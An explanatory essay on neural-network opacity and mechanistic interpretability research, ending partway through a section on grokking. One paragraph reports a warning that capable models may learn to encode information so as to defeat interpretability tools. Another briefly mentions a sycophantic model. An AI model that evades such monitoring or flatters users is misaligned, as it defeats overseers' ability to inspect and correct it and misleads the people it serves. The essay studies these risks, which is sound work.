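# Are neural networks black boxes, and can interpretability research open them?

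## What it means to call a neural network a black box

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by an automatic training procedure, and only a little on rules written by a programmer. Neural networks recognise images, steer vehicles and, as large language models, write text. Their developers can look up every number inside them, but usually cannot explain, in terms they understand, why those numbers lead to that behaviour. People often call networks black boxes for this reason, though the name is slightly misleading because the numbers are visible. *Opacity* means that people cannot explain a system's behaviour even with full access to its parts. Researchers disagree about how long the opacity of neural networks will last and how much it matters. Some expect it to be permanent. Others hope to remove it through mechanistic interpretability, the research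 field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Some think the worry is overdone, because human brains are opaque too.

The problem arose early, in a mid-1990s medical project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each fact about the patient a single weight and adds up the results. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a second dataset, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

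The project chose logistic regression anyway. The researchers had also trained a rule-based system, which was less accurate than the networks but readable, and one of its rules gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide admissions would have sent home patients whom admission was saving. Measuring the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care and marking them as low-risk would have improved its score.

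Because the rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, the researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too, though nobody had read it in a network. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients or deleting the asthma input, but they could not list the other patterns like it. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also have received aggressive treatment. A network might then recommend sending them home, and no doctor could have found that out by looking at the weights. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix it there by changing one number.

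Their caution looks justified in hindsight. Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed one of the old datasets (14,199 patients, 46 facts about each) with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up values from a separate curve for each fact and a few charts for pairs of facts. The model showed the asthma pattern, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, possibly for the same reason. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana later said he thought the 1990s network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them. His view is an inference from the data and does not rest on an examination of the network itself.

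The newer model reached an AUC of 0.857 on that dataset, against 0.843 for logistic regression, closing most of the gap with the neural networks. Some customers prefer readable models. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes an insurance company that chose a rule-based model over a more accurate neural network because its people could relate to it. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), computer scientists expect some transparent methods to do well on problems that already come as abstract facts, but less well at extracting facts from raw data. Neural networks are worth using mainly for raw data, such as images and recordings, rather than for patient records, which are already lists of facts.

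### A network small enough to read

The arithmetic inside a neural network is simple. In a small network, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, might feed two hidden neurons, which feed one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies each input by a *weight*, a number learned in training that sets how strongly one unit affects another. It then adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. Neurons at the same stage form a layer, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

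Suppose training has produced this network:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

All four weights into the hidden neurons are 1, and the two weights into the output are 1 and −2. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, a small table can record all of the network's activity.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
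| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The reader now has every value but must still work out what the network computes, because the weights include no description of it. The first hidden neuron adds the inputs. The second stays at zero until the sum passes 1, and then equals the excess. The output is the sum minus twice the excess, so a single 1 gives 1 and a pair of 1s gives 2 − 2 = 0. The network therefore detects whether exactly one input is on, which logicians call exclusive or.

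The four outputs also don't determine how a network computes them. A different network, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and output h₁ + h₂, gives the same four answers by computing the size of the difference between the inputs. When both inputs are 0.5, the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe this as a common motive for looking inside networks, since many algorithms can solve the same task and success does not reveal which one a network uses. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the same problem at full scale, where several plausible explanations may fit one behaviour and researchers often propose them after the fact.

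Nobody picks the weights in a real network. Training starts from arbitrary values and improves them by gradient descent, which nudges each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. Suppose the first network is already correct except for its last weight, w, which is −1 instead of −2. The inputs 1 and 1 then give 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. The squared error is (2 + w)², and at w = −1 its slope is 2. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from −1 to −1.2, the output drops to 0.8, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.64. Further steps bring the weight closer to −2. Real training adjusts all the weights together, over a great many examples, and nobody writes down "exclusive or" at any point. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, but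 not what they learn.

The argument above took a paragraph to cover six weights. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has roughly 10 million hidden units and 175 billion trainable numbers, according to *A Neural Network* (2023). Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist, told Nautilus that to claim some understanding of AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million weights, a person would need some understanding of all 60 million. That standard may be too strict. A short description was enough to understand the small network without keeping every number in mind. Researchers disagree largely about whether large networks have such descriptions.

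### Opacity under full access

The philosopher Chirimuuta describes a black box as a device or piece of code that turns inputs into outputs without showing how. She argues that neural networks are not literally black boxes by that standard, because their builders know so much about the internal architecture. A customer who types questions into a commercial chatbot does face a literal black box. The company's engineers do not, since they can read and alter any part of the system, but they still lack an explanation of what it does.

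In 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a Humvee. One day the vehicle swerved as it came up to a bridge, and he had to grab the wheel. Although he had programmed the network himself and had full access to it, he ended up studying it almost as an outsider would. According to Scientific American, he found the cause only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. It had been using grassy roadsides to find the direction of the road, and this method failed at the bridge.

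In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep an algorithm secret, or the people it affects may lack the training to read it. The gap between the algorithm's procedure and human-scale reasoning may also be so wide that even an expert with the code cannot follow how it reaches its results. Disclosure and education address the first two sources but not the third. The pneumonia researchers had built their own networks and knew how to read them, so they faced only the third.

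The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a person can have about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular run, with its actual data and hardware. A neural network's developer can log every activation, which gives a good deal of run transparency. Reading the code helps less than it would in ordinary software, because the code mostly multiplies tables of numbers, and the differences between trained networks lie in those numbers. The developer lacks functional transparency most of all.

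An older scheme comes from David Marr, who studied vision and the brain. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) restates his three levels and applies them to language models. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns how it represents and solves the problem, and the implementational level concerns the physical material that carries out the procedure. Language models show capabilities that nobody could predict from their training objective, data and architecture, even though people appear to know all three levels. Developers choose the training objective, the software defines a series of matrix multiplications, and engineers understand the hardware.

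Part of the puzzle is that "algorithm" can mean two things. For the first small network, "multiply, add, replace negatives with zero" is an algorithm, and so is "take the sum and subtract twice the excess over 1". Anyone could have given the first description before training, and it also fits the second network, which works differently. Finding the second description required studying the trained weights.

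### Four strengths of "we understand it"

People on both sides of the dispute use "understand" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is *naming the parts*, which means saying what a component responds to or stands for. In the first small network, for example, h₂ is the excess over 1. (Researchers dispute whether single neurons are the right parts to name in large networks, since a network may store more features than it has neurons.) *Explaining one output* means tracing how a given input led to its result. In the small network, the inputs 1 and 1 gave 0 because the doubled excess cancelled the sum.

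*Predicting behaviour in new situations* requires more. Someone who knows the algorithm can say, before running the network, that inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 will give 1. The strongest claim is *ruling a behaviour out*, which takes only two lines for a network this small. If s is the sum of the inputs, the output is 0 when s is negative, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is greater than 1, so it can never exceed 1. The other network's output can exceed 1, since inputs of 2 and 0 give 2. The four tests in the table could not have shown which network could be relied on to stay within this limit.

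The demands get stronger, from naming a system's parts to ruling out further dangers, but a person can meet a later one without meeting the earlier ones. An experienced user may predict a system's behavior quite well without being able to name any of its parts. Pomerleau's tests explained one swerve and let him predict trouble wherever the grass ran out, but they didn't rule out other causes. The pneumonia researchers had the strongest demand, which was to rule out further patterns that would endanger patients. A logistic regression at least has a finite list of weights that a doctor can review one at a time.

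### The objection that the mechanism is already known

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that it is a mistake to call neural networks black boxes. They object to extending mysterianism, which they define as the idea that the human mind cannot be understood, to machines that people made. People know the structure of these networks because they designed and built them. They also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function, from inputs to target outputs, the networks are trained to approximate. The paper's writers do not take unpredictable behaviour as evidence against this, because every computational system "from pendulums to databases" behaves in ways that people cannot fully predict or control, and experts still understand such systems. They conclude that claims that nobody understands neural networks do not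 use "understanding" as a technical term and have the effect of selling AI by mystifying it. They call such claims "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

In one sense of the word, the builders of a neural network know its mechanism. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) takes its definition from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen: a mechanism is a structure that performs a function in virtue of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. A network's neurons, multiplications and layers fit that definition, and its builders know them exactly. But Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms nest inside one another. A biologist can treat the firing of a biological neuron as a simple step or explain it by ion channels, and the word "mechanism" applies at either level. Someone can therefore know the mechanism at one level but not at another.

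The usual reply to Guest and colleagues is that someone can know a network's arithmetic without knowing its algorithm. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a version of this reply in 2023. In a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they wrote that they understand the mathematics of the trained network exactly, "but we don't understand why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviors we see". Gyges makes the same distinction in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* People understand the matrices, gradient descent and the training objective, because somebody had to write them down, but they have no deep understanding of what training produces.

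The pneumonia project supports this reply. Its researchers had all three kinds of knowledge that Guest and colleagues list, yet they could not say whether their networks treated pregnancy as protective. The asthma pattern did come from hospital records, so a defender of the objection might answer that the researchers were ignorant about the data and not the machine. But someone still has to examine a given model to find out which patterns it has absorbed. The rule-based system learned about asthma and missed chest pain, while the later readable model showed both.

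*Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. They knew the task completely, but when they took the trained network apart, they found that it turned addition into rotation around a circle, using Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities that nobody had taught it and its designers had not expected. Only people who already knew that mathematics could have recognised the method. The architecture and the target function had not settled how the network would do the task, so discovering its method seems to count as understanding.

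The pendulum comparison is the best part of the objection, because failing to predict a system is not the same as failing to understand it. A physicist who cannot forecast a double pendulum can still explain why, since two swings that start almost identically soon diverge. Nobody can offer even that kind of explanation for most of what a large network does. Guest and colleagues therefore have a good case against anyone who concludes from "we don't know how it works" that the machine is uncanny, or who uses the phrase as advertising. Their case is much weaker against an engineer who says that she cannot yet explain a particular output or rule out a particular failure. However, the reply shows only that there is often an algorithm left to find, and the algorithm of a very large network may be too long for anyone to state.

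## The case that neural networks will stay opaque

Researchers have worked out how networks with six weights and networks trained on clock arithmetic work. Pessimists accept those successes but doubt that anyone will repeat them on a large language model. Some think no short explanation of such a model exists. Others think one may exist, but that people will not find it, or will find it too late for it to be useful.

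### Solutions with no short description

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that leading models are probably too complex to explain briefly. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation people can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably have built something much smaller in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

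Almost no terabyte file can be described exactly in a kilobyte. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible descriptions of that length. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so there are 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible files of that size, and each description can match at most one of them exactly. But trained weights are not random, and nobody needs to recover every digit of them. Many settings of the weights produce nearly the same behaviour, and one description of that behaviour would cover all of them.

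The stronger part of the argument is about what a summary leaves out. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that much of a model's complexity deals with unusual cases that no simple rule gets right, and that those are often the cases where risks arise. For example, "exclusive or" is a fair summary of the first small network above and covers all four rows of the table, but it doesn't show that inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 produce 1.

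Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. Models often keep their general behaviour even after researchers remove entire layers, and Hendrycks and Hiscott take this as a sign that the organisation matters more than the individual parts. They therefore want researchers to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use those patterns to steer models. They are pessimistic about explaining a network from its smallest parts upwards, but quite hopeful about other research on its insides. Williams and colleagues reject the charge that the field is reductionist, because mechanisms can contain smaller mechanisms. They think the patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to study could be parts of a mechanism.

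Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record, and call its returns so far "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, a more recent tool, have also disappointed in some practical tests.

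Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford University, calls this criticism too harsh in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for inspecting image classifiers to find one that outperformed its rivals. The discovery of induction heads, components of language models that continue repeated patterns, later led to better versions of a different kind of network. But Potts says he still has no success story to point to in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit inside the model.

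Potts also considers the general claim that faithful explanations must grow with the system until they are useless. He answers that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and neural networks ought to be easier to understand because people designed and built them. His argument is a good reason to keep trying, and he describes it as a call to action, but it doesn't show that interpretability research will succeed.

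A stronger answer is that a long description can still be easy to understand. A telephone directory has no short description, but it is still clear because the rule for using it is simple and each entry can be read without the others. Language models store many facts, and part of a full explanation of a model may resemble a directory. Someone asking about one behaviour would then need to read only a few pages of the explanation. But Hendrycks and Hiscott are right if the entries constantly affect one another, because a few pages read alone would then be unreliable.

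According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, said in an October 2024 talk that he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks. He thought the reasons were fundamental, though people might find some interesting clues. He put his hope in systems that reach their answers by steps people can interpret. He has since become more optimistic about AI in general. HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume* reports that he told Fortune in a January 2026 interview that he was very confident people could build AI without hidden goals. But his confidence centres on a new design he calls Scientist AI, not on interpreting existing networks.

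Bengio is also one of five senior advisers on the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, who see real uses for mechanistic interpretability. An adviser need not agree with everything in a survey, and this one is compatible with his doubt anyway. Barez and colleagues call the step from a network's distributed numbers to a readable account "inherently lossy". They cannot say how much is lost, because measuring the loss would require the understanding that the account is supposed to provide.

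### Training for performance alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, is known for calling neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices". The argument behind the phrase is that gradient descent only reduces the error, and no term in its formula rewards a network that people can follow. The two exclusive-or networks score equally well on the table, so the error on those four rows does not favour the more readable one. Programmers name their variables and divide their programs into functions because other people will have to maintain them, but gradient descent is under no such requirement. If unreadable solutions greatly outnumber readable ones, or perform slightly better, training will usually end at an unreadable one.

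Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* makes the same point with a familiar comparison, that people grow these networks like plants rather than build them like bridges. It quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the founders of interpretability research, who has said that a large fraction of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

The premise seems right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Animals didn't evolve to be easy to study, yet biologists still find pumps, valves and feedback loops in them. They also find a lot that they cannot explain, and textbooks favour the successes. Readable structure may be a side effect of solving a problem well, if the problem itself has parts. Barez and colleagues recount some early evidence for this. Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of the image classifier AlexNet detected edges. In networks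 that process text, other researchers then found single neurons that kept track of quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, though nobody had trained the networks to have such neurons.

Researchers now openly dispute how common readable neurons are. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, blamed the apparent opacity of networks largely on bad tools and a failure of imagination. Yudkowsky responded with a sceptical parable, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. His general argument cannot settle the dispute, because it gives a reason not to count on readable neurons but no reason to think they are rare.

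The problem would become more serious if training made networks harder to read. Barez and colleagues warn that once developers deploy or publish tools for reading networks, sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in ways that make the tools less effective, for example by spreading a computation over many components. For now, this is a concern about the future. Developers could presumably reduce the risk by not using the tools' readings as a training signal.

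### Understanding that arrives too late

Even if people could understand any given network with enough work, they might always be several models behind. Barez and colleagues use the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what models do and what people know about how models do it, and they warn that this gap may widen as models grow. *Unboxing the Black Box* likewise describes models as growing in size and opacity faster than researchers can follow.

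One reason neural networks may stay opaque is that detailed interpretability tools need a lot of computing power. Probes, simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a network's activations, need little, but they often give only a coarse picture. One tool that gives a finer picture is the cross-layer transcoder, a second network that researchers train to imitate the computations of the first in a more readable form. Training one for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU hours, and Barez and colleagues consider the method out of reach for the largest models.

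The work also takes a lot of human time, even when the network is tiny. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of how small networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations or shuffles. In 2024, a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader explanation that included them. Over the same period, companies released several generations of language models.

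This is the pessimists' least certain argument about the long run, because it depends on two rates of progress that can both change. Researchers already use language models to write descriptions of features, and other software to propose candidate circuits, so better AI may also speed up the study of AI. Someone still has to check the descriptions that one opaque model writes about another, and nobody knows whether that checking will become the new bottleneck. Potts is wary of writing off any line of research because it has been slow, having seen neural networks go from a supposed dead end to the centre of AI. The Hyperdimensional essay points out that engineers also ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. However, AI models change design every few months, and steam engines did not. The argument also depends on companies continuing to release models they do not understand,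 and companies and governments can decide whether that happens.

### Searches that no efficient method can complete

Another argument relies on mathematical proof rather than a forecast about research. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how much computation it takes to find the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. They define a circuit as a subset of the network's neurons. A circuit is *sufficient* for an input if it still gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. A sufficient circuit is *minimal* if no smaller subset of its neurons is sufficient, so removing any neuron from a minimal circuit changes the output.

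The first small network has two hidden neurons, so it has four possible circuits if we always keep the inputs and the output. For the inputs 1 and 0, h₁ alone gives the right output of 1. With both neurons removed, the output is 0, so h₁ is a minimal sufficient circuit for that input. For the inputs 1 and 1, h₁ alone wrongly gives 2. Someone who tested h₁ only on the other three rows of the table would have thought that it worked on every input. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if it works on particular known inputs and global if it works on every possible input. They think this difference partly explains why circuits that pass researchers' tests often fail elsewhere.

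Checking every subset of a network's neurons quickly becomes impossible as the network grows. Each neuron can be either included or left out, so n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets. Two neurons have 4, ten have 1,024, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons, and its number of subsets has 92,477 digits. Even a search limited to small circuits can still be infeasible. The same model has about 2 × 10⁴⁸ sets of exactly ten neurons, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need trillions of times the age of the universe.

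A problem can have a huge number of candidate answers and still be easy. A list of 300 names has more possible orders than 300 neurons have subsets, but a computer can alphabetise it at once because it doesn't have to try every order. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many questions about circuits have no fast method that always works, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. If that assumption were false, fast methods would exist for thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found one. An *NP-complete* problem is one where checking a proposed answer is easy but finding one is, on this assumption, intractable in general. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as difficult.

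| What someone wants to find | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Harder class (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| A minimal sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open question | Open question |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
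| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Easy | Open question |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Easy | Open question |

"Easy" here means that the time needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The hard versions of the sufficient-circuit problem stay hard even when the network is shallow, and the smallest sufficient circuit is hard even to approximate.

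Researchers get results with existing tools by answering an easier question. One automated method removes a component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour hardly changes. This can go wrong in the first small network. With the inputs 1 and 1, removing h₁ changes the output from 0 to −2, and removing h₂ changes it to 2, so the method keeps both. But removing both leaves the output at 0, so neither was needed for that output. Adolfi and colleagues would call the pair *quasi-minimal*, meaning that it has at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, but others may be superfluous. A researcher can easily find such a circuit by deleting neurons one by one until the output changes and then putting the last one back, which takes at most one test per neuron.

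All of these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method works on every network, including networks built to be difficult. Delivery companies plan good routes even though finding the best route is NP-hard, and trained networks may likewise have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the evidence so far is against it, since current tools give inconsistent results. They suggest some ways around the problem. For instance, the NP-complete questions can be translated into satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, for which good software already exists. No efficient translation of this kind is available for finding a sufficient circuit that holds on all inputs.

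The proofs apply to sets of neurons in multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered design used in the small examples and in part of every standard language model. Accounts based on other units, such as features spread across many neurons, would need their own analysis. The proofs also slightly weaken Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer from the lack of a simple replacement for a big network that no simple account of it exists. If simple accounts are often intractable to find, failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists.

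### Readable models as the alternative

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and use models they can read from the start, such as short lists of rules. She argued that an explanation that agreed with an opaque model in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar point about edge cases but propose a different remedy.

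The remedy sacrifices little quality in some areas. The pneumonia records are a counterexample, or nearly one, to the common assumption, which Potts mentions, that quality and interpretability inevitably conflict. Rudin's case is much weaker for raw data such as images, sound and text. For example, no list of rules can write an essay as a large language model can.

Researchers have therefore tried to make neural networks themselves more readable. Barez and colleagues survey several such designs, including training that forces most weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to follow. It is hard to say how much making a network more readable reduces its performance at full scale, partly because researchers have seldom measured readability. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, complain that in more than a decade of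 work on computer vision, researchers have put almost all their effort into building and comparing methods of explanation, and little into asking how interpretable the models are or whether they are improving.

### What each argument threatens

Only Yudkowsky's argument directly challenges the weakest kind of understanding, *naming the parts*. A network that never had to be readable might have no parts that people have words for. The complexity results pose little threat to naming, since finding the neurons that respond to a given set of examples is one of the easy problems. They do threaten *explaining one output*, at least when the goal is to find the smallest set of neurons behind it. They are a greater threat to *ruling a behaviour out*, which requires a claim about every possible input.

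Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument applies mainly to predicting behaviour in new situations and ruling behaviours out, because a summary is most likely to fail in unusual cases. If Bengio is right, his doubt would apply to all four, though interpretability could still provide an occasional clue. The gap between capability and understanding would also affect all four, but only for the newest models and only while companies release them faster than researchers can study them. Rudin's argument casts doubt on any explanation of an opaque model that is simpler than the model, even an explanation of a single output. Her alternative makes all four much easier, but mostly for problems that people can already write down as a table of facts.

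## The case that neural networks can be understood

Optimists mostly accept that large networks are complicated and that gradient descent does nothing to keep them readable. They still expect people to understand these networks, because experiments on a network are easy to run and exact, the world that networks learn about has structure, similar parts turn up in different networks, and AI can do more and more of the research.

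### Complete access

A researcher with a copy of a network can record every activation, change any weight and run the network again as often as she likes. If she suspects a neuron matters to an answer, she can set it to zero and see whether the answer changes, as with h₁ and h₂ in the first small network. Biologists can rarely do anything this exact to an animal, and never to every cell at once.

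Some optimists use a thought experiment to argue that neural networks can be understood. Suppose that scientists in the 1960s receive a set of alien AI systems, some about as clever as a rat and some as clever as a person. The scientists cannot copy, pause or rerun them. They can insert at most ten electrodes into each system, and each electrode is much larger than the circuits it is supposed to measure. Neuroscientists have worked under much the same conditions, and nobody designed brains to be readable either. Yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that a current through certain parts of a rat's brain acted as a reward and changed what the rat did. That is more than the slow progress of interpretability research would lead anyone to expect from a few electrodes. The optimists conclude that researchers who can measure everything in a neural network should find a lot more.

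The comparison with neuroscience has weak points. Finding a reward region in an animal's brain gives scientists a useful clue, but it doesn't tell them what the animal is planning. Critics expect more clues of this kind but doubt that they will add up to a full account, because a very capable system may use concepts that people cannot follow, just as most people cannot follow a string theorist. Researchers can also ask a volunteer in a brain scanner to tell the truth and then lie, which gives them labelled examples for a lie detector. Getting a model to lie verifiably is harder, though once researchers manage it they can collect thousands of examples. People who make the comparison also concede that the famous findings about the brain are a selection of successes.

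Full access to a network makes a guess about it easy to test, but someone still has to come up with the guess. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many of the searches they studied are intractable even with complete access.

### Whether matrices are the problem

Optimists doubt that AI would be easier to understand if people built it from something other than matrices (tables of numbers), despite what Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" suggests. Large numbers of simple connected units may be the only practical route to general intelligence. Every clever animal has them, and neural networks took only a few years to overtake the vision and translation systems that programmers had spent decades designing by hand. Matrices may also be the easiest version of such a network to study, because the units update in step and their connection strengths are stored in a file. Biological neurons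 fire at different times, and scientists struggle to measure the strength of even one connection.

Optimists mainly argue that a language model is hard to read because of what it has learned. Text describes everything people talk about, including things that don't exist. Any system that predicted text as well as GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, would need an elaborate picture of the world, which would be hard to read in any format. Optimists add that whether something is inscrutable depends more on the reader than on the thing. An astronomer in 1600 could have called Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions inscrutable, but Johannes Kepler soon found his laws of planetary motion in them.

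Kepler's work with Tycho's tables is a poor example because the tables recorded the movements of planets, which follow simple laws. A network's weights are the mechanism itself rather than measurements of something simpler, and nothing guarantees that simple laws lie behind them. Some of the difficulty also comes from the network rather than the world, since networks often use the same neurons for unrelated things. A network with separate modules and few connections between them might be easier to read, even if each module was still a set of matrices. If matrices are the most readable option, people who cannot read them will have no easier description to use.

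Training a network and then studying it may be the quickest way to find a readable program. Some critics suspect a contradiction in the optimists' position, since people could have written any readable program that researchers extract from a network, but nobody may be able to find such a program directly. In principle, anyone could rewrite a network like the small ones above as a decision tree, which is a branching list of yes-or-no questions. However, the tree might be astronomically large, and a search that started from decision trees might never reach it.

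If a network works by capturing real structure in the world, people who already know that structure will find the network easier to understand. But a network that captures most of what people have written about will need a very long description, as Hendrycks and Hiscott say.

### Features, circuits and universality

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues looked for readable structure in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They wanted to study networks as biologists study cells, spending thousands of hours on single neurons and weights if necessary. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of meaningful *features*, such as a curve or a floppy ear, which a network represents in one neuron or in a direction (a weighted combination of several neurons). The second is that weights connect features into *circuits* that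 people can read as algorithms. The third, *universality*, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

The researchers' best evidence is a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. When they generated images to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves. The photographs that activated it most also contained curves at the expected angle. As they rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle became active. They also worked out from the weights how the neuron detects a curve. At each point along its curve, it has positive weights from simpler detectors for curves in a similar direction, and negative weights from detectors for curves in the opposite direction. Finally, they set all the weights by hand to match this account, and the handmade detectors behaved much like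 the trained ones. They admit that a curve detector might still respond to something else in rare cases.

The same network also shows why this work is hard. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition*, and they think it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, as long as features that share neurons, such as cars and dogs, seldom appear together. They link it to *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections.

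The optimists' case would be much stronger if universality were true, meaning that the same features form in every network. Much of what researchers learn from one model would then carry over to the next, which would ease the pessimists' worry that research will always be several models behind. Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that would cover many models. If universality is mostly false, researchers will have to start again with each new model and can only hope to keep up with a few important ones. Olah's team found curve detectors in four different image networks, and saw a couple of simple features form again in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They call this evidence anecdotal, and features other than simple visual ones may not recur across networks.

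### The network that learned to add

The clearest success so far is the clock-arithmetic network mentioned earlier. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump *grokking*.

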